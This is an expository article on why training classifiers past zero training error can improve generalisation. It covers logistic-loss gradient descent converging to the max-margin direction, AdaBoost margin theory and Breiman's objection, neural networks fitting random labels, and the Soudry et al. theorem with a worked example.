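# Training past zero training error: gradient descent, maximum margins and memorisation

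## What it means for a classifier to reach zero training error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the animal they show. To train one, engineers gather examples whose labels they already know, and a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the program's output matches those labels. Training error is the share of these examples that the classifier labels wrongly, and a large enough classifier often reaches zero. Engineers who keep training past that point often get a classifier that does better on new inputs. Bao (2026) sums up this pattern as "train longer, generalize better" in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*.

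A classifier can keep changing after it labels every training example correctly. This is because training directly reduces the training loss rather than the error, and the loss can keep falling after the error reaches zero. Linear classifiers are simple enough to show this by hand.

### Error, loss and gradient descent

Suppose each input is a vector x of d numbers and each label y is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, also of d numbers. It computes the score w·x, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and outputs the sign of that score. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. This boundary always passes through the origin, but appending an extra entry of 1 to every input removes that restriction in the original space. A training set is linearly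 separable if at least one w gives every example a score with the correct sign.

Test error is the share of fresh examples, drawn from the same source as the training set, that a classifier mislabels. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) split it into training error plus a remainder, the generalisation gap. The split is true by definition, but it is useful here because at zero training error the gap equals the test error. Any later improvement in test error must therefore come from a smaller gap.

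Training error is also a poor target for an optimiser. A small change in w usually leaves every label as it was, so the error has no slope to follow, and finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for it. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth substitute. Let u be the label times the score, u = y(w·x), which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. The logistic loss on one example is

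log(1 + exp(−u)).

The logistic loss equals about 0.69 at u = 0 and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake when u is negative. When u is large and positive, it shrinks like exp(−u), a property called an exponential tail. The training loss L(w) is the average of this loss over all training examples.

Gradient descent reduces this average in small steps:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)).

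Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. For the logistic loss, each step adds to w a small multiple of yx for every training example, proportional to 1/(1 + exp(u)). This factor is 0.95 for a misclassified example with u = −3 and 0.05 for a correctly classified one with u = 3. It approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it.

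### Length and direction

Doubling a w that already separates the data doubles every score without changing any sign. The training error stays at zero, but the loss falls. For an example with u = 2, the loss drops from 0.127 to 0.018 at u = 4 and 0.0003 at u = 8. Another doubling would lower it again, so no finite w minimises the loss. It only approaches zero as the weights grow without bound.

Gradient descent cannot stop at a finite w either. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, which takes the dot product of the loss gradient with any separating vector v. Each training example contributes the slope of the loss at its current score u, which is negative, times y(v·x), which is positive. The sum of these products is negative, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with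 a small enough step size, drives the gradient towards zero. Both can hold only if every u goes to infinity, and the length of w with it.

By contrast, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, stops changing w after finitely many steps on separable data. It adds yx to w whenever it processes an example with u below 1 and otherwise leaves w unchanged.

Because w grows during training, it helps to consider its length ||w|| and its direction w/||w|| separately. The length multiplies every score by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect the predicted label. In logistic regression, where users read 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) as the probability of the label +1, the length affects how confident the output looks. Doubling it raises a score of 2 to 4, and the probability from 88% to 98%. The direction determines the decision boundary, and therefore the label assigned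 to every input. If test error changes after the training data are separated, the change comes from a change in direction.

Bao tracks the direction and length of w separately through training and finds that gradient descent keeps turning the direction after w separates the data. Driving the loss to zero doesn't require this turning, since taking the first separating w and increasing its length without limit would also do it.

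### The margin

Suppose a training set has two positive examples, at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a negative one at (−3, −3). Any w with two positive entries labels all three correctly, so every direction between east and north separates the data. The boundary for w = (3, 1) passes within 0.63 of the example at (0, 2), while the boundary for w = (1, 1) stays 1.41 away from both positive examples. A new positive example at (−1, 2), one unit to the left of (0, 2), gets a score of −1 and the wrong label with w = (3, 1), but a score of +1 and the right label with w = (1, 1).

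The normalised margin measures the difference. It is the smallest u over the training set, divided by ||w||, and for a separating w it equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Hardt and Recht stress that the division is essential, because without it scaling up the weights could produce any margin. The separating classifier with the largest normalised margin is the max-margin solution. On the graph paper, it points in the direction of (1, 1), since turning it either way brings the boundary closer to one of the positive examples. Those two examples lie exactly at the margin and determine the solution, and they are called its support vectors. The negative example is 4.24 from the boundary, and removing it would not change the solution.

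To find the max-margin solution in general, rescale each separating w so that its smallest u equals 1. Its normalised margin is then 1/||w||, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest vector. This gives the hard-margin problem:

minimise ||w||² subject to u ≥ 1 for every training example.

In the example, the two positive points require 2w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both is (½, ½), with length 0.71 and margin 1/0.71 = 1.41, matching the drawing. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) showed how to train such classifiers and reported good generalisation on optical character recognition compared with other learning algorithms. The method became the hard-margin support vector machine. It explicitly maximises the margin, whereas the logistic loss contains no margin term.

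### Why a large margin should help

A classical argument bounds the number of corrections the perceptron makes. Suppose some direction separates the data with normalised margin γ, and no input is longer than D. Each correction moves the weight vector w at least γ along that direction, but adds at most 2 + D² to its squared length. After m corrections, w has advanced at least mγ and has length at most √(m(2 + D²)). It cannot have advanced further than its length, so m is at most (2 + D²)/γ², regardless of the number of dimensions.

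In a 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this count to bound the probability of a mistake on a new example, and Hardt and Recht retell the proof. We take n + 1 examples from a source that a hyperplane can always split, set one aside, train the perceptron on the other n until it makes no more corrections, and test it on the one left out. We repeat this for each example in turn. If the perceptron never needed a correction on some example when it had all n + 1, leaving that example out doesn't change the final w, which labels it correctly. Only the examples that caused corrections can produce failures, and there are at most (2 + D²)/γ² of them. Because all the examples are independent draws from one source, the one left out is equivalent to a new one. So the probability of a mistake on a new example is at most the expected value of (2 + D²)/γ², divided by n + 1.

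That result depends on the margin that the data allow. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 a theorem about the margin that a particular classifier achieves, which is what one needs in order to compare two separators of the same data. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, state it for inputs of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every w with normalised margin at least γ on all of them has a test error of at most

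c · ( ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant. Again d is absent. Bounds that count parameters grow with d and lose all content once d exceeds n, but this one can hold in a space of any dimension, provided that the margin is wide enough for the number of examples. Halving the margin costs about a factor of four in data.

Larsen and Schalburg also tighten the first term to ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n). With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the older term is 0.85 and the newer one is 0.056, before multiplication by the constant. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the older bound guarantees almost nothing at this sample size. The new bound is the best possible up to constants, because some data distributions match it.

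For other distributions the true error can be far lower. A margin bound is only an upper bound on error, so a classifier with a narrow margin may still do very well, and may even do better than one with a wider margin. In the graph-paper example, if new positive examples tended to appear around (2, −3), then (3, 1) would label them correctly and the max-margin solution would not. As the margin grows, the upper bound on error falls. Test error often falls too, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats margin theory as "an important clue, not a complete explanation".

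### Many solutions with zero error

Even in two dimensions, the three examples on the graph paper leave a quarter-circle of separating directions. Modern models allow a far wider range of solutions. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit any labelling of its training set. A linear classifier is overparameterised when its inputs are linearly independent, because the equations w·x = y then have a solution for any set of labels. Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as examples. Such a classifier can fit wrong labels too. Fitting every training label, including any wrong ones, is called interpolation.

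Zero training error is very weak evidence of how well an overparameterised model generalises. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) points out that when there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit the data, and only some of them generalise. Training can still produce a model that generalises well. Hardt and Recht give the example of an Inception neural network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes. The network labels every training image correctly and still gets nearly 86% of the test images right, where guessing would get 10%.

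Engineers often use explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, to push a model towards simpler solutions. The Inception network reached 86% test accuracy without any. Adding a weight penalty and random cropping of the training images raised this to 89%, a small gain compared with the accuracy it reached without them.

The loss tends to zero as the weights grow along (3, 1), (1, 1) or any other separating direction, so it cannot explain which solution training reaches. That depends on the training algorithm and its starting point. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some zero-error solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not require it.

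The easiest case to work out is linear regression, where the loss is the squared difference between score and label. If gradient descent starts at w = 0, every step adds a combination of the training inputs to w, so w is always a linear combination of those inputs. In the overparameterised case, infinitely many solutions have zero loss, but only one is a linear combination of the training inputs, and it is the shortest. If gradient descent converges to zero loss, it must reach this solution, even though the loss does not penalise length.

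When gradient descent minimises the logistic loss on separable data, the length of w goes to infinity, so "the shortest solution" has no meaning for w itself. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of w still converges to that of the max-margin solution.

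## Two unexplained observations: boosting and random labels, 1998 to 2017

Nearly two decades before that proof, researchers were using boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak classifiers into one accurate classifier by letting them vote. They noticed that adding classifiers could keep lowering the test error after the training error had reached zero. A related puzzle came up with neural networks in the 2010s. The networks fitted their training sets perfectly and still did well on new inputs, even though they could have fitted random labels just as well.

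### How AdaBoost works

AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, is the best-known boosting algorithm. It uses a base learner, which is any method for training simple classifiers. A common choice is a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its entries. Given n training examples, each labelled +1 or −1, AdaBoost proceeds as follows.

1. Give every example the same importance, 1/n.
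2. Train a base classifier h, counting each example according to its importance. Let ε be the total importance of the examples that h mislabels.
3. Give h the voting weight a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which grows as ε shrinks.
4. Multiply the importance of every example that h mislabels by exp(a), and that of every other example by exp(−a). Then rescale the importances so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, add up the outputs of the base classifiers, each times its voting weight, and output the sign of the total.

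If ε is 0.2, then a is 0.69, and step 4 doubles the importance of the examples that h mislabels and halves that of the rest. After rescaling, the mislabelled examples hold exactly half of the total importance, so h does no better than chance on the new weighting and the next base classifier has to differ from it. The reweighting continues even after the vote labels every training example correctly, because individual base classifiers still make mistakes. The importance then collects on the examples that the vote gets right most narrowly.

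### The letter experiment

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on "letter", a benchmark with one class for each of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Their base learner was C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8%. The boosted trees together reached zero training error after five rounds, when their test error was 8.4%. The test error then fell to 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000, when the trees had more than two million nodes in total.

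In *Arcing classifiers*, the statistician Leo Breiman compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote. Boosting did better on several real datasets if it ran far past zero training error.

The theory of the time gave no reason to run AdaBoost for more than a few rounds. Freund and Schapire had proved in 1997 that the test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows like √(TV/n). T is the number of rounds, and V is the VC dimension of the base classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Between round 5 and round 1,000, this term grows by a factor of 14, but the measured test error fell by almost two thirds.

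### The margin explanation

Schapire and colleagues proposed that the vote was becoming more decisive. With the voting weights scaled to add up to 1, the margin of an example is the total weight of the votes for its correct label minus the largest total for any wrong label. It lies between −1 and 1. With two classes, an example whose correct label gets 80% of the vote has a margin of 0.6.

This is the margin of a linear classifier, measured with the L1 norm instead of the Euclidean length. The classifier's input is a vector of the outputs of all possible base classifiers, and its weight vector w contains the voting weights. The margin of an example is its u, the label times the score, divided by the L1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The smallest margin in the training set is the normalised margin in the L1 norm.

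On the letter data the training error was zero at rounds 5, 100 and 1,000, but the margins increased. After five rounds, 7.7% of the examples had a margin below 0.5, and the smallest margin was 0.14. The smallest margin was 0.52 after 100 rounds and 0.55 after 1,000, so the margins, like the test error, changed mostly in the first 100 rounds.

Schapire and colleagues then proved a bound that contains the margins and leaves out the number of rounds. Suppose there are N possible base classifiers and two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every weighted vote satisfies, for every θ > 0,

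test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c · √( (ln n · ln N / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where c is a constant. A similar bound holds for infinitely many base classifiers, with their VC dimension in place of ln N.

The proof approximates the full vote with a smaller, equally weighted vote among k base classifiers, drawn at random in proportion to their original voting weights. On an example with margin above θ, the probability that the small vote is wrong shrinks exponentially in kθ², so k of roughly ln(n)/θ² is enough for it to match the full vote on nearly all such examples. There are at most N^k of these small votes, few enough to guarantee that each has a similar error on the training set and on new data. A vote of a thousand trees with wide margins therefore generalises about as well as a much smaller vote.

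A second theorem covers the tendency of AdaBoost to widen margins. After T rounds, the share of training examples with margin at most θ is no larger than the product, over the rounds, of

2√( ε^(1−θ) (1 − ε)^(1+θ) ).

If ε is 0.2 in every round and θ is 0.1, each factor is 0.857, and after 50 rounds at most 0.05% of the examples have a margin of 0.1 or less. In practice, ε rises towards ½ as boosting gives more importance to difficult examples, which weakens the guarantee.

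The bound on test error is also very loose. Schapire and colleagues estimated that it becomes meaningful only for training sets with tens of thousands of examples, and AdaBoost did far better in their experiments than the bound guaranteed. The bound explains why the test error fell on the letter data, but could not have predicted that it would reach 3.1%.

### Breiman's objection

If wide margins are the reason for low test error, an algorithm that produces wider margins should do better than AdaBoost. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this with an algorithm called arc-gv. It follows the same steps as AdaBoost but reduces each voting weight by

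½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the smallest margin of the vote so far. As long as the base learner keeps finding good enough classifiers, the smallest margin under arc-gv converges to the largest value possible. Breiman boosted decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. The margins were wider than AdaBoost's across the whole training set, yet the test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

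Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five datasets, with trees of 16 leaves, 500 rounds and ten random splits of the data. They confirmed Breiman's main finding and also measured the depth of the trees, which is the largest number of tests a tree applies to an example before classifying it.

| Dataset | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Average tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
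|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

All the trees had 16 leaves, but arc-gv's were deeper. Many more 16-leaf trees are possible if deep ones are allowed, so arc-gv was in effect selecting from a larger set. This makes N larger in the bound, which can cancel the benefit of a wider margin. The individual trees also overfitted more under arc-gv. On the breast cancer data, the average gap between a tree's training and test error was 4.1 percentage points with arc-gv and 3.5 with AdaBoost.

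This reconciles Breiman's result with the bound, but it explains some data better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms produced trees of almost the same depth, and the gaps for single trees were 2.0 and 1.9 points. Yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's, and tree depth can hardly explain all of that difference.

Reyzin and Schapire then controlled for tree complexity by using decision stumps, which are all equally complex because each has a single split. After 100 rounds, averaged over 100 trials, AdaBoost had lower test error than arc-gv on four of the five datasets, though mostly by small amounts, such as 6.28% against 6.38% on the digits 4 and 9. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on only three datasets, while AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's on all five. They argued that since the bound depends on the whole distribution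 of margins, it gives no reason to expect arc-gv to have lower test error here.

On the three datasets where arc-gv had the larger minimum margin, that margin was on average negative for both algorithms, so both still mislabelled some training examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training past zero error. It also did not produce the decisive case, in which one algorithm has larger margins throughout but both use equally complex base classifiers. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any base learner would allow such a test.

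*Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) reviews the dispute and describes a "delicate and complex balance" between the margins, the base learner, the data and the boosting algorithm. It also cites a proof that the smallest margin under AdaBoost reaches at least half the largest possible value. AdaBoost therefore widens margins, but nobody had shown that maximising the smallest margin lowers the test error.

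### When boosting overfits

Boosting can also overfit. Mease and Wyner (2008) quote Freund and Schapire's description of its "relative (but not complete) immunity to overfitting". In some experiments by Grove and Schuurmans in 1998, test error rose slightly after a very large number of rounds.

Schapire and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which each base classifier outputs one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else, or the same label everywhere. A vote of such classifiers can fit any training set by singling out each example, and AdaBoost will slowly find such a vote. Its training error goes to zero while its test error does not improve. The margins in this vote are of order 1/n, too small for the bound to guarantee anything. The margins distinguish this vote from the one on the letter data, which also has zero training error.

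### Boosting as coordinate descent

AdaBoost widens margins because of the loss it reduces, the sum of exp(−u) over the training examples, rather than through any explicit instruction. This exponential loss has the same tail as the logistic loss. *Boosting Algorithms* credits Breiman with the insight that AdaBoost is a form of gradient descent.

The link takes only a few lines to derive. Each round multiplies an example's importance by exp(a) or exp(−a), so after several rounds the importance is proportional to exp(−u), the example's share of the loss. Adding a new base classifier with voting weight a multiplies the total loss by

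(1 − ε) exp(−a) + ε exp(a).

This is smallest when a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is the weight in step 3. That choice multiplies the loss by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 0.8 when ε is 0.2. The reduction is the same whether or not the vote still mislabels any training example. Each round changes only one voting weight, a procedure called coordinate descent.

On separable data, the voting weights therefore grow without limit, just as the weights of logistic regression do under gradient descent. Their direction depends on the step size. With the full steps of step 3, AdaBoost does not always reach the largest L1 margin. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that it approximately reaches this margin if every step is multiplied by a fixed small constant. Practitioners already scaled their steps down because it worked well, and called this shrinkage. Telgarsky also showed that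 the margin approaches its maximum as fast as in algorithms designed to maximise it.

The L1 norm appears because the algorithm moves one coordinate at a time. Take a single training example at (2, 1) with the label +1, and start at w = 0. The loss is always steeper in the first coordinate, so coordinate descent increases only the first weight and w points along (1, 0). This direction has the largest L1 margin, 2. Gradient descent on the same loss changes both weights at once, in the ratio 2 to 1, so w points along (2, 1), the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. A new input at (−1, 3) gets the label −1 from the first classifier and +1 from the second.

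### What a vanishing penalty selects

A penalty on the weights leads to the same kind of solution. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, studied the w that minimises

(sum of the losses on the training examples) + λ · (size of w),

where the size is, for example, the sum of the absolute weights or of their squares. For any λ above zero this has a solution of finite length. They asked what happens to its direction as λ shrinks to zero.

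They proved that on separable data the direction converges to the max-margin solution in the norm of the penalty, provided that the loss falls quickly enough and the max-margin solution is unique. For a loss ℓ(u) that never reaches zero, the condition is that

ℓ((1 − s)u) / ℓ(u) → ∞ as u → ∞, for every s between 0 and 1.

The ratio is exp(su) for the exponential loss, so the condition holds, as it does for the logistic loss. For a loss that falls like 1/u, the ratio stays at 1/(1 − s) however large u becomes, so the theorem does not apply.

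The proof uses the fact that, for long weight vectors, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss. For the three examples on graph paper, the direction (1, 1) has a normalised margin of 1.41 and (3, 1) has one of 0.63. At length t, the exponential loss is at most 3 exp(−1.41t) along (1, 1) and at least exp(−0.63t) along (3, 1), so (1, 1) must have the lower loss once t exceeds about 1.4. With more examples or more similar margins, the required length is greater but still finite. A weaker penalty allows a longer w, so as the penalty approaches zero, the direction of w approaches the one with the widest margin.

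A companion paper, *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004), linked this to boosting. The solutions from successive rounds of boosting approximately match the solutions for a gradually loosening L1 constraint. Stopping early is therefore much like choosing a stronger penalty, and running boosting forever on separable data amounts to removing the penalty altogether.

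Rosset and colleagues thought that keeping some penalty would usually give better predictions than going all the way to that limit, though they had also seen max-margin solutions do reasonably well. Hastie (2006), in *Regularization Paths*, was more definite and told an audience of statisticians that "somewhere along the path is often better" than its end.

### Larger networks with lower test error

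The puzzle reappeared in another form with neural networks. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and replaces negative results with zero, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Neyshabur and colleagues varied the number of hidden units and used no explicit regularisation.

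On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Larger networks could not fit the training data any better, but their test error kept falling, even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. This contradicted the usual expectation that their extra capacity would make them overfit.

A larger network might do better only because a small one cannot represent the true rule. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label to match its output. Any larger network could then represent the rule exactly. When they trained networks on 2,000 of the relabelled examples, test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. It also fell when they replaced 5% of the labels with random ones.

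Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, each trained to the end, so their comparison does not show what longer training does to any one network. They altered the loss so that training could finish, because the weights would have kept growing with ordinary cross-entropy, the version of the logistic loss for several classes. Their loss matched cross-entropy until the correct class's score led by 11, and dropped to exactly zero at a lead of 13.

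Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that training was favouring solutions with small weights, and that the size of the weights limits a network's capacity better than the number of units does. They also showed that penalising the squares of all the weights in such a network is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights, with each hidden unit's incoming weight vector limited to length 1. This is because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The sum of squares is smallest when the two have equal length, and the unit then contributes the product of their lengths to half the sum. A wide network under this penalty resembles a boosted vote, with hidden units as the base classifiers. The experiments did not establish that unpenalised training behaves as if the penalty were there, and Neyshabur and colleagues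 offered this only as a possible explanation.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the Inception network that reached almost 86% test accuracy without regularisation, and described it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. To find out whether something about the networks or their training prevented memorisation, they replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks again with the same settings. The images then carried no information about the labels, so the networks could lower the training error only by memorising.

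The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of two image-recognition networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and one with three such layers. The ImageNet experiments used a full-size Inception network, trained on about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The table compares training accuracy on random labels with test accuracy on the true labels.

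| Network and dataset | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, true labels, no regularisers (%) | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 89.05 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.82 | 76.07 | 81.22 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 53.35 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 99.34 | 50.51 | 50.39 |
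| Full Inception, ImageNet | 95.20 | 59.80 | 77.84 |

The small Inception and AlexNet used random cropping and a weight penalty as regularisers, and the two plain networks used only a weight penalty. The regularisers on ImageNet were distorted copies of the training images, a weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The networks trained on random labels classified about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, no better than guessing. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. The small Inception network also fitted images whose pixels Zhang and colleagues had shuffled at random or replaced with noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, but the networks still learned the remaining pattern while memorising the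 random labels. Later work on why memorised labels can do so little harm started from results like these.

Networks of this size have more than enough weights to memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to give any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 cropped images of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

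These results ruled out explanations based on capacity measures that depend only on the architecture and the inputs. Such measures are the same whether a network is trained on true labels or random ones, so they cannot explain the difference in test error. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average degree to which the best model in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. It is close to 1, its largest possible value, for models that fit random labels perfectly. The corresponding bound then allows a gap of 100% between training and test error, which is no restriction. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail in the same way.

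Regularisers could not be the main explanation either. Without them, the small networks kept most of their accuracy, and the ImageNet network lost 18 percentage points but still classified 59.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The ImageNet network's test accuracy had peaked at 63.2% earlier in training, so stopping early would have helped. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw no such benefit.

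Margins and the size of the weights both depend on the labels, so both were natural candidates for explaining test error. Zhang and colleagues tested size in a linear model on a very large set of features computed from the MNIST images. They took the shortest weight vector w that reproduced every training label exactly. Its test error was 1.2% and its length about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the length rose to 390. They concluded that the length of w does not predict test error. The comparison is not a clean test of margin theory, because the transform also changes the scale and arrangement of the inputs, and margin bounds depend on the margin relative to the length of the inputs.

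### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise random labels does not necessarily treat real ones the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for differences during training. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data, and recorded which examples it labelled correctly. With real data, the network labelled many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They argued that an example is easy when it fits a pattern that many others share, and that memorisation cannot use shared patterns.

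Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out examples with correct labels. This accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, and fell as they memorised the wrong labels. The decision boundaries also became more complicated, as measured by the share of held-out images whose predicted label would flip after an imperceptibly small change to the pixels. This share rose sharply as the networks went from fitting the real labels to fitting the random ones. Dropout slowed the memorisation of random labels considerably, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

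The order of learning helps to explain why a network can pick up a real pattern despite many wrong labels. But the harm in these experiments came while the training error was still falling towards zero, which the networks then reached by fitting the wrong labels. The letter experiment used data without added noise and followed a classifier after its training error had reached zero. Training past zero error could therefore have quite different effects in the two cases.

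### What was missing

A large network has solutions with zero training error that are useless on new inputs. Adding the test images to the training set with random labels produces such a solution on purpose. Ordinary training on real data avoids these solutions, and by 2017 the reason was known only in special cases. One was linear regression, where gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest solution. For the logistic loss and cross-entropy, Rosset and colleagues had found the limiting direction of the weights, but only with a penalty that shrinks to zero, and Telgarsky's theorem applies to an algorithm that changes one weight at a time. No comparable result existed for these losses under plain gradient descent, which changes all the weights at once and uses no penalty.

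## The theorem of Soudry and colleagues, 2017 to 2018

In October 2017, Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, plain gradient descent on the logistic loss, with no penalty on the weights, turns w towards the max-margin solution. Their first version covered almost all linearly separable datasets, and the 2018 journal version covers all of them. They did not expect the result to greatly surprise readers who already associated gradient descent with penalties on the Euclidean length, but they knew of no earlier statement of it.

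### The statement

From here on, x stands for yx, the input multiplied by its label. This simplifies the notation, because every example then has the label +1 and its u is w·x. The training loss is now the sum of the losses rather than their average, which only changes the scale of the step size. All logarithms are natural.

The theorem makes four assumptions.

1. The data are linearly separable, so some w gives every example a positive score.
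2. The loss ℓ(u) is positive and smooth, and it decreases towards zero as u grows. Its slope ℓ′(u) changes by at most β per unit of u, and does not fade to zero for badly misclassified examples.
3. The slope has an exponential tail. For large u, −ℓ′(u) lies between (1 − exp(−au)) exp(−u) and (1 + exp(−bu)) exp(−u), for some positive constants a and b.
4. The step size η is fixed and smaller than 2/(βσ²), where σ² is the largest sum of squared scores that any weight vector of length 1 gives to the training set.

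The logistic loss meets the second and third assumptions, with β = ¼. Gradient descent may start from any w(0). After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem, the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. "Almost all" has its technical meaning here: if the inputs come from a distribution with a density, the probability of drawing an exception is zero. Even for the exceptions, ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The first term therefore outgrows the second in every case, and the direction w/||w|| converges to ŵ/||ŵ||.

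### A two-point example

Suppose there are only two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2). The hard-margin problem requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, ½). This vector points 26.6° above the horizontal axis, its normalised margin is 1/||ŵ|| = 0.894, and both examples are support vectors.

With the exponential loss, the training loss is exp(−w₁) + exp(−2w₂). An exact solution is possible for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, in which w moves continuously and t is the time elapsed. The two weights then change independently of each other:

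dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2 exp(−2w₂).

Starting from w = 0, the solution is

w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

Both scores are positive as soon as t exceeds zero, so the training error is zero in every row of this table.

| Time t | Training loss | Length of w | Angle of w | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 49.3° | 0.653 |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 5.50 | 33.0° | 0.839 |
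| 10⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.6 | 29.9° | 0.867 |
| 10⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.9 | 28.3° | 0.881 |
| Limit | 0 | infinite | 26.6° | 0.894 |

At t = 0 both examples have the same coefficient in the gradient, so w first moves in the direction x₁ + x₂ = (1, 2), at an angle of 63.4°. Because x₂ is longer, its score rises faster and its coefficient shrinks sooner. At time t the coefficients are 1/(1 + t) for x₁ and 1/(1 + 4t) for x₂, so their ratio approaches 4 to 1. The direction of movement therefore approaches that of 4x₁ + x₂ = (4, 2), which is parallel to ŵ.

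Subtracting ŵ log t from w leaves the remainder ρ(t), which tends to (0, log 2), or about (0, 0.69). Because of this offset, the direction of w is still 1.7° from its limit at t = 10⁸. The offset doesn't shrink to zero, so its effect on the direction fades only as w gets longer.

The starting point loses its influence in the same way. If w starts at (0, 5) instead of zero, its angle is 47.3° at t = 100, compared with 33.0° in the table. By t = 10⁴ the two angles are 30.9° and 29.9°, and by t = 10⁸ both round to 28.3°.

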